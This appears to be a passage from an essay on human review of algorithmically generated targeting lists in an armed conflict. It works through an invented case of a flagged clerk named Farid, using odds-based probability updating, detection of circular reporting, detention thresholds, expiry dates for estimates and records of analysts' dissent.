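| Evidence | He is a member | He is a commander's cousin | His job requires the calls |
|---|---|---|---|
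| Weekly calls to two commanders | Expected | Possible | Expected |
| Calls only during office hours | Somewhat surprising | Surprising | Expected |
| Name on the electricity office's payroll | Somewhat surprising | Neither | Expected |

Farid is on the list because of his weekly calls, but they do little to show whether he is a member of the group or has an ordinary job that requires them. The evidence in the other two rows is more useful for this, and the staff would not have looked for it if it had considered only one explanation. Farid turns out to work for the electricity office, and he calls the commanders to arrange safe passage for the repair crew when fighting brings down a power line.

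Farid's job at the electricity office makes his calls less incriminating, but it doesn't prove he is innocent. An armed group would like to have someone in that office, and he could be both a clerk and a member. An analyst using a grid can miss this if she treats its columns as mutually exclusive and crosses out membership as soon as another explanation fits. She has to estimate how much the job weakens the evidence from the calls.

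Software may help with the grid. Probasco and colleagues mention REASON, an American intelligence research agency's programme intended to challenge analysts' conclusions and improve their arguments. A language model could likewise suggest an explanation that nobody had considered. Letting the model decide which explanation is right is riskier. CSET warns that these models can fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation.

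### Sources that repeat one another

Suppose that four more items in Farid's file describe him as a suspect: an informant's report, a police watch list, an allied intelligence summary and a paragraph written by a language model. All four may repeat the original score rather than corroborate it. Perhaps the force gave its list to the police last month, the informant heard about Farid from a policeman, the ally summarized the informant's report and the language model summarized everything.

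Counting such items separately is double counting, and a claim that comes back through other channels is circular reporting. The remedy is to trace every item to the first person or sensor that observed something, and to count items with the same origin once. Staff should not assume that their software does this. NATO STO's *NATO Chief Scientist Report*, a review of the alliance's research from 2010 to 2021, found that operational processes at the time could not detect circular reporting automatically. Some systems may have improved since. Tracing is harder in an alliance, because two members might analyse the same satellite image and each send out a report that doesn't identify it.

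Two sources with different origins may still not be independent, because both may make the same mistake for the same reason. An honest shopkeeper who has never heard of the list might call Farid a member because he has seen Farid talking to the commanders. The software drew the same conclusion from the same work contacts. The analyst should ask each source what they saw as well as whom they suspect.

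### Revising the estimate

The staff can now combine the evidence. The simplest way is to use odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. The invented province's list contains 18,000 members and 9,800 other people, so the odds that a listed person is a member are 1.84 to 1, or a probability of 65 per cent.

Each new fact changes the odds by a factor called the likelihood ratio:

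new odds = old odds × (share of listed members for whom the fact is true ÷ share of listed non-members for whom it is true)

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by themselves plus one.

Suppose that a government job explains the suspicious calls of 10 per cent of the members on the list and 60 per cent of the people wrongly on it. The ratio is 10 ÷ 60, or one-sixth, so the odds that Farid is a member fall from 1.84 to about 0.31, and the probability falls to 23 per cent. Counting people gives the same result. Of the 18,000 listed members, 1,800 have such a job, as do 5,880 of the 9,800 wrongly listed people. Farid is one of these 7,680 people, of whom 1,800, or 23 per cent, are members.

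The comparison has to be between people on the list. An analyst who instead looked at the whole province might find that 10 per cent of members have such a job, compared with only 2 per cent of other adults. She would then multiply the odds by five and conclude that Farid is 90 per cent likely to be a member. Her figures could be correct, but she would have counted the evidence from his calls twice. The model flagged Farid because of his calls, and it flags non-members with this kind of job far more often than other non-members. That is why people with such jobs make up 2 per cent of the province's non-members but 60 per cent of the non-members on the list.

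Without the evidence about the job, the probability that Farid is a member is 65 per cent. An informant then names him. Of the listed people he is asked about, this informant names 80 per cent of the members and 20 per cent of the non-members, so his report is four times as likely if Farid is a member as if he is not. The report raises the probability to 88 per cent. If the informant merely repeats the list, however, he will name everyone on it, members and non-members alike. The likelihood ratio is then 1 instead of 4, and the probability stays at 65 per cent.

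Often the analyst will not know whether an informant is repeating the list. If there is an even chance that he is, he would name on average 90 per cent of members and 60 per cent of non-members, a ratio of only 1.5.

| What the analyst learns about Farid | Odds multiplied by | New odds | Probability of membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the flag | 1 | 1.84 | 65% |
| His job explains the calls | 1/6 | 0.31 | 23% |
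| An independent informant names him | 4 | 7.35 | 88% |
| An informant who repeats the list names him | 1 | 1.84 | 65% |
| An informant with an even chance of repeating the list names him | 1.5 | 2.76 | 73% |
| His job explains the calls and an independent informant names him | 4/6 | 1.22 | 55% |

The last row multiplies the two ratios, which is valid only if the informant is as reliable about people with Farid's job as about everyone else. If the informant accuses every clerk who talks to the commanders, his report adds little information about a clerk, and the probability should stay near 23 per cent.

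ODNI's rules do not allow an analyst to state a likelihood and her confidence in it in the same sentence. She might write that Farid is unlikely to be a member, then say in a separate sentence that her confidence is low because she has seen only one payroll record. A commander can then tell that a telephone call to the electricity office might change the estimate.

### Why a probability cannot settle the decision

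Suppose Farid has no job that explains his calls, and the independent informant has raised the estimate to 88 per cent. That figure still does not show whether he fights or keeps the accounts, which may determine whether the force can lawfully attack him.

The probability required depends on what the force wants to do. Asking the governor about Farid does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so 30 per cent might be enough. Detention is more serious. If the commander considers it four times as bad to detain an innocent man as to leave a member free for now, detention makes sense only when the probability is above 80 per cent, because at 80 per cent four of every five people detained would be members. If he considers it nine times as bad, the figure rises to 90 per cent and Farid should stay free. The commander cannot determine from phone data, however much he has, whether four or nine is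 right. The legal limits on detention and attack apply whatever weights he chooses.

The staff should assess the consequences of detaining or killing a man in a separate document, preferably written by different people. Otherwise, strong evidence that he is a member can make people too optimistic about those consequences. Suppose Farid is both a clerk and a member, and is the only person both sides trust to arrange repairs to the power lines. Detaining him might leave a hospital without electricity for weeks, however strong the evidence of his membership.

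Estimates of consequences are usually weaker than estimates of membership. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few battlefield models, apart from those based on physics, have been adequately validated. They also note that some uncertainty remains however much data a force collects, just as nobody can predict the next toss of a coin even after thousands of tosses have shown it to be fair. A village's reaction to an arrest is harder to predict than a coin toss, because villagers can change their minds and nobody can repeat the arrest a thousand times. The staff can give a rough range, explain what it depends on and name an early sign that the estimate is wrong, such as repair crews refusing to go out. ODNI already asks analysts to identify such signs.

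### Recording disagreement

Suppose Farid's analyst puts the probability at 23 per cent, while a signals officer still puts it at 65 per cent because he thinks the armed group places its members in government offices. Averaging the two would give 44 per cent, a figure that neither of them believes. It would also hide that they disagree about how many members hold such jobs. The commander should see both estimates and what the disagreement is about, because somebody may be able to resolve it.

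ODNI requires agencies to tell readers about significant differences in judgement. An analyst who thinks her superiors are distorting the evidence can complain to an independent ombuds, but normally has to go through her own agency's procedures first. This is too slow if the force plans to detain Farid tonight. A command could let any analyst request a delay, and a named officer would have to answer in writing before the operation goes ahead. The officer could refuse, but an investigator would later know he had seen the objection.

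In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, a 2026 commentary for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Marijan wants such records to cover operators, commanders and legal advisers, and to be good enough for an independent review. She discusses Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American strike in Iraq in 2024. Journalists identified him as the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials acknowledged using AI-assisted targeting. A dated record of the output, the objections and the replies could show what that acknowledgement alone does not, including whether the software made a mistake, whether somebody noticed it and whether a commander overruled them.

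### Expiry dates

An estimate becomes less reliable with time even if it was right at first. Suppose that 3 per cent of the armed group's members leave it each month. If Farid was 88 per cent likely to be a member in May and nobody learns anything more about him, the probability falls to about 61 per cent after a year and 42 per cent after two. If the commander requires 80 per cent before detaining anyone, the probability is too low after just over three months, so the staff could give Farid's entry an expiry date in early August.

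Facts go out of date at different rates. A vehicle's position may be useless after ten minutes, whereas a building may serve the same purpose for decades and then change use within weeks. Some entries should also expire after certain events, however recent the entries are. An amnesty, a ceasefire or a wave of displacement could make every estimate of who belongs to a group in a district unreliable overnight.

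Before the strike on the school in Minab, commanders reportedly overrode warnings that their information was old. An entry that passes its expiry date should therefore come off the list of approved targets until somebody adds new evidence. Clicking a button to extend the date or running the same model again on the same records should not count as new evidence. A commander who needs an exception in an emergency should have to sign for it and give a reason.

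If 5,000 entries expire on the same morning, staff will be tempted to renew them without reviewing them. They can reduce this risk by spreading out the expiry dates and deleting entries that nobody plans to use.

### A limit on the number of names

A command can work out how many names its staff can review properly. Suppose six analysts each have six hours a day for this work, and a proper review takes 90 minutes. They can review 24 names a day, so the province's list of 27,800 would take them more than three years.

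With an explicit limit, a commander who asks for 100 names a day can find more analysts, wait longer or choose which names matter most. Without one, the staff will probably get through the 100 by cutting each review to about 22 minutes. The commander would see more completed reviews on his screen, but their quality would fall. With the limit, he has to face this trade-off and decide what to do.

The staff should first review people facing proposed actions that are serious and hard to undo, even if others on the list have higher scores. The remaining names can wait, provided nobody else can act on them in the meantime. This condition is easy to overlook when several units share a list, because a name one unit has set aside for later may look like an approved target to another.

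### Is this too slow?

Commanders may object that nine steps take too long in a war. The British government's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* acknowledges that surveillance produces more data than people can process. An enemy who decides faster also has an advantage. If a rocket launcher is firing at a town, an officer cannot spend 90 minutes considering rival explanations.

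He does not need to, because the rocket launcher's behaviour largely shows what it is. He can concentrate on whether it is still there, who is nearby and whether he can stop it with less harm. Farid's case is different because he will probably still be living in the same house next week. The amount of review should depend on how much harm an error would do and how much the force would lose by waiting.

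Staff can also do much of the work in advance. A file on the district could contain the electricity office's payroll, the reasons local people call commanders and the name of someone to ask. Software can search these records quickly, which leaves the analyst more of her 90 minutes to judge what she finds.

Part of the objection remains, because some members will escape while analysts check their files, and some of them may go on to kill people. A commander who accepts this should do so knowingly, and may reasonably demand faster reviews when an attack is imminent. CSET warns of the opposite danger, that organizations will make hasty or under-resourced decisions because they overestimate what their software can do.

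Adding steps might not make reviewers think more, either. Marijan worries that human judgement in war is becoming procedural, and a form with nine boxes could make this worse. Staff in a hurry will copy yesterday's rival explanations into today's file. A command can tell that the procedure has stopped working if reviewers never remove a name or if every form contains the same sentence about alternatives. An outside team could also repeat a small random sample of reviews and compare the results.

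### Are the numbers falsely precise?

A second objection is that nobody knows whether a government job explains the calls of 60 per cent of wrongly flagged people. Analysts would often have to guess, and the resulting probability of 23 per cent can look like a measurement. This is a fair criticism of a single figure, so the usual remedy is to repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest values the staff considers plausible.

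Suppose that between 50 and 75 per cent of the list is right, so the starting odds are between 1 and 3. Suppose also that Farid's job divides those odds by between 3 and 12. The probability that he is a member is then between 8 and 50 per cent. Even the upper end is far below the 80 per cent that the commander requires for detention, so the commander can reject detention without knowing the exact figure.

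The informant's report is a harder case. With the same starting odds and no explanation for the calls, a report that multiplies the odds by between 2 and 8 gives a probability from 67 to 96 per cent. The commander's 80 per cent threshold falls inside this range, so he cannot tell from the calculation whether the evidence is strong enough. The staff should look for another source, or choose an option such as surveillance that would be reasonable at either end of the range.

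Words can express the result without suggesting too much accuracy. On ODNI's scale, 23 per cent is "unlikely", 65 per cent is "likely" and 88 per cent is "very likely". But the categories have sharp boundaries, so a change from 79 to 81 per cent would turn "likely" into "very likely". Scoring the quality of reports raises similar problems. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale*, asks whether ODNI's scale for checking compliance with its standards is reliable or valid. A high score for compliance would not prove that the analyst was right about Farid.

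Leaving out the numbers would not remove the guesses. An analyst who writes only that Farid's job "casts doubt" on the flag has still judged how common such jobs are among members and among innocent people, but nobody can check her judgement. If she writes down 10 and 60 per cent, a colleague who knows the electricity office can tell her that 10 is too low.
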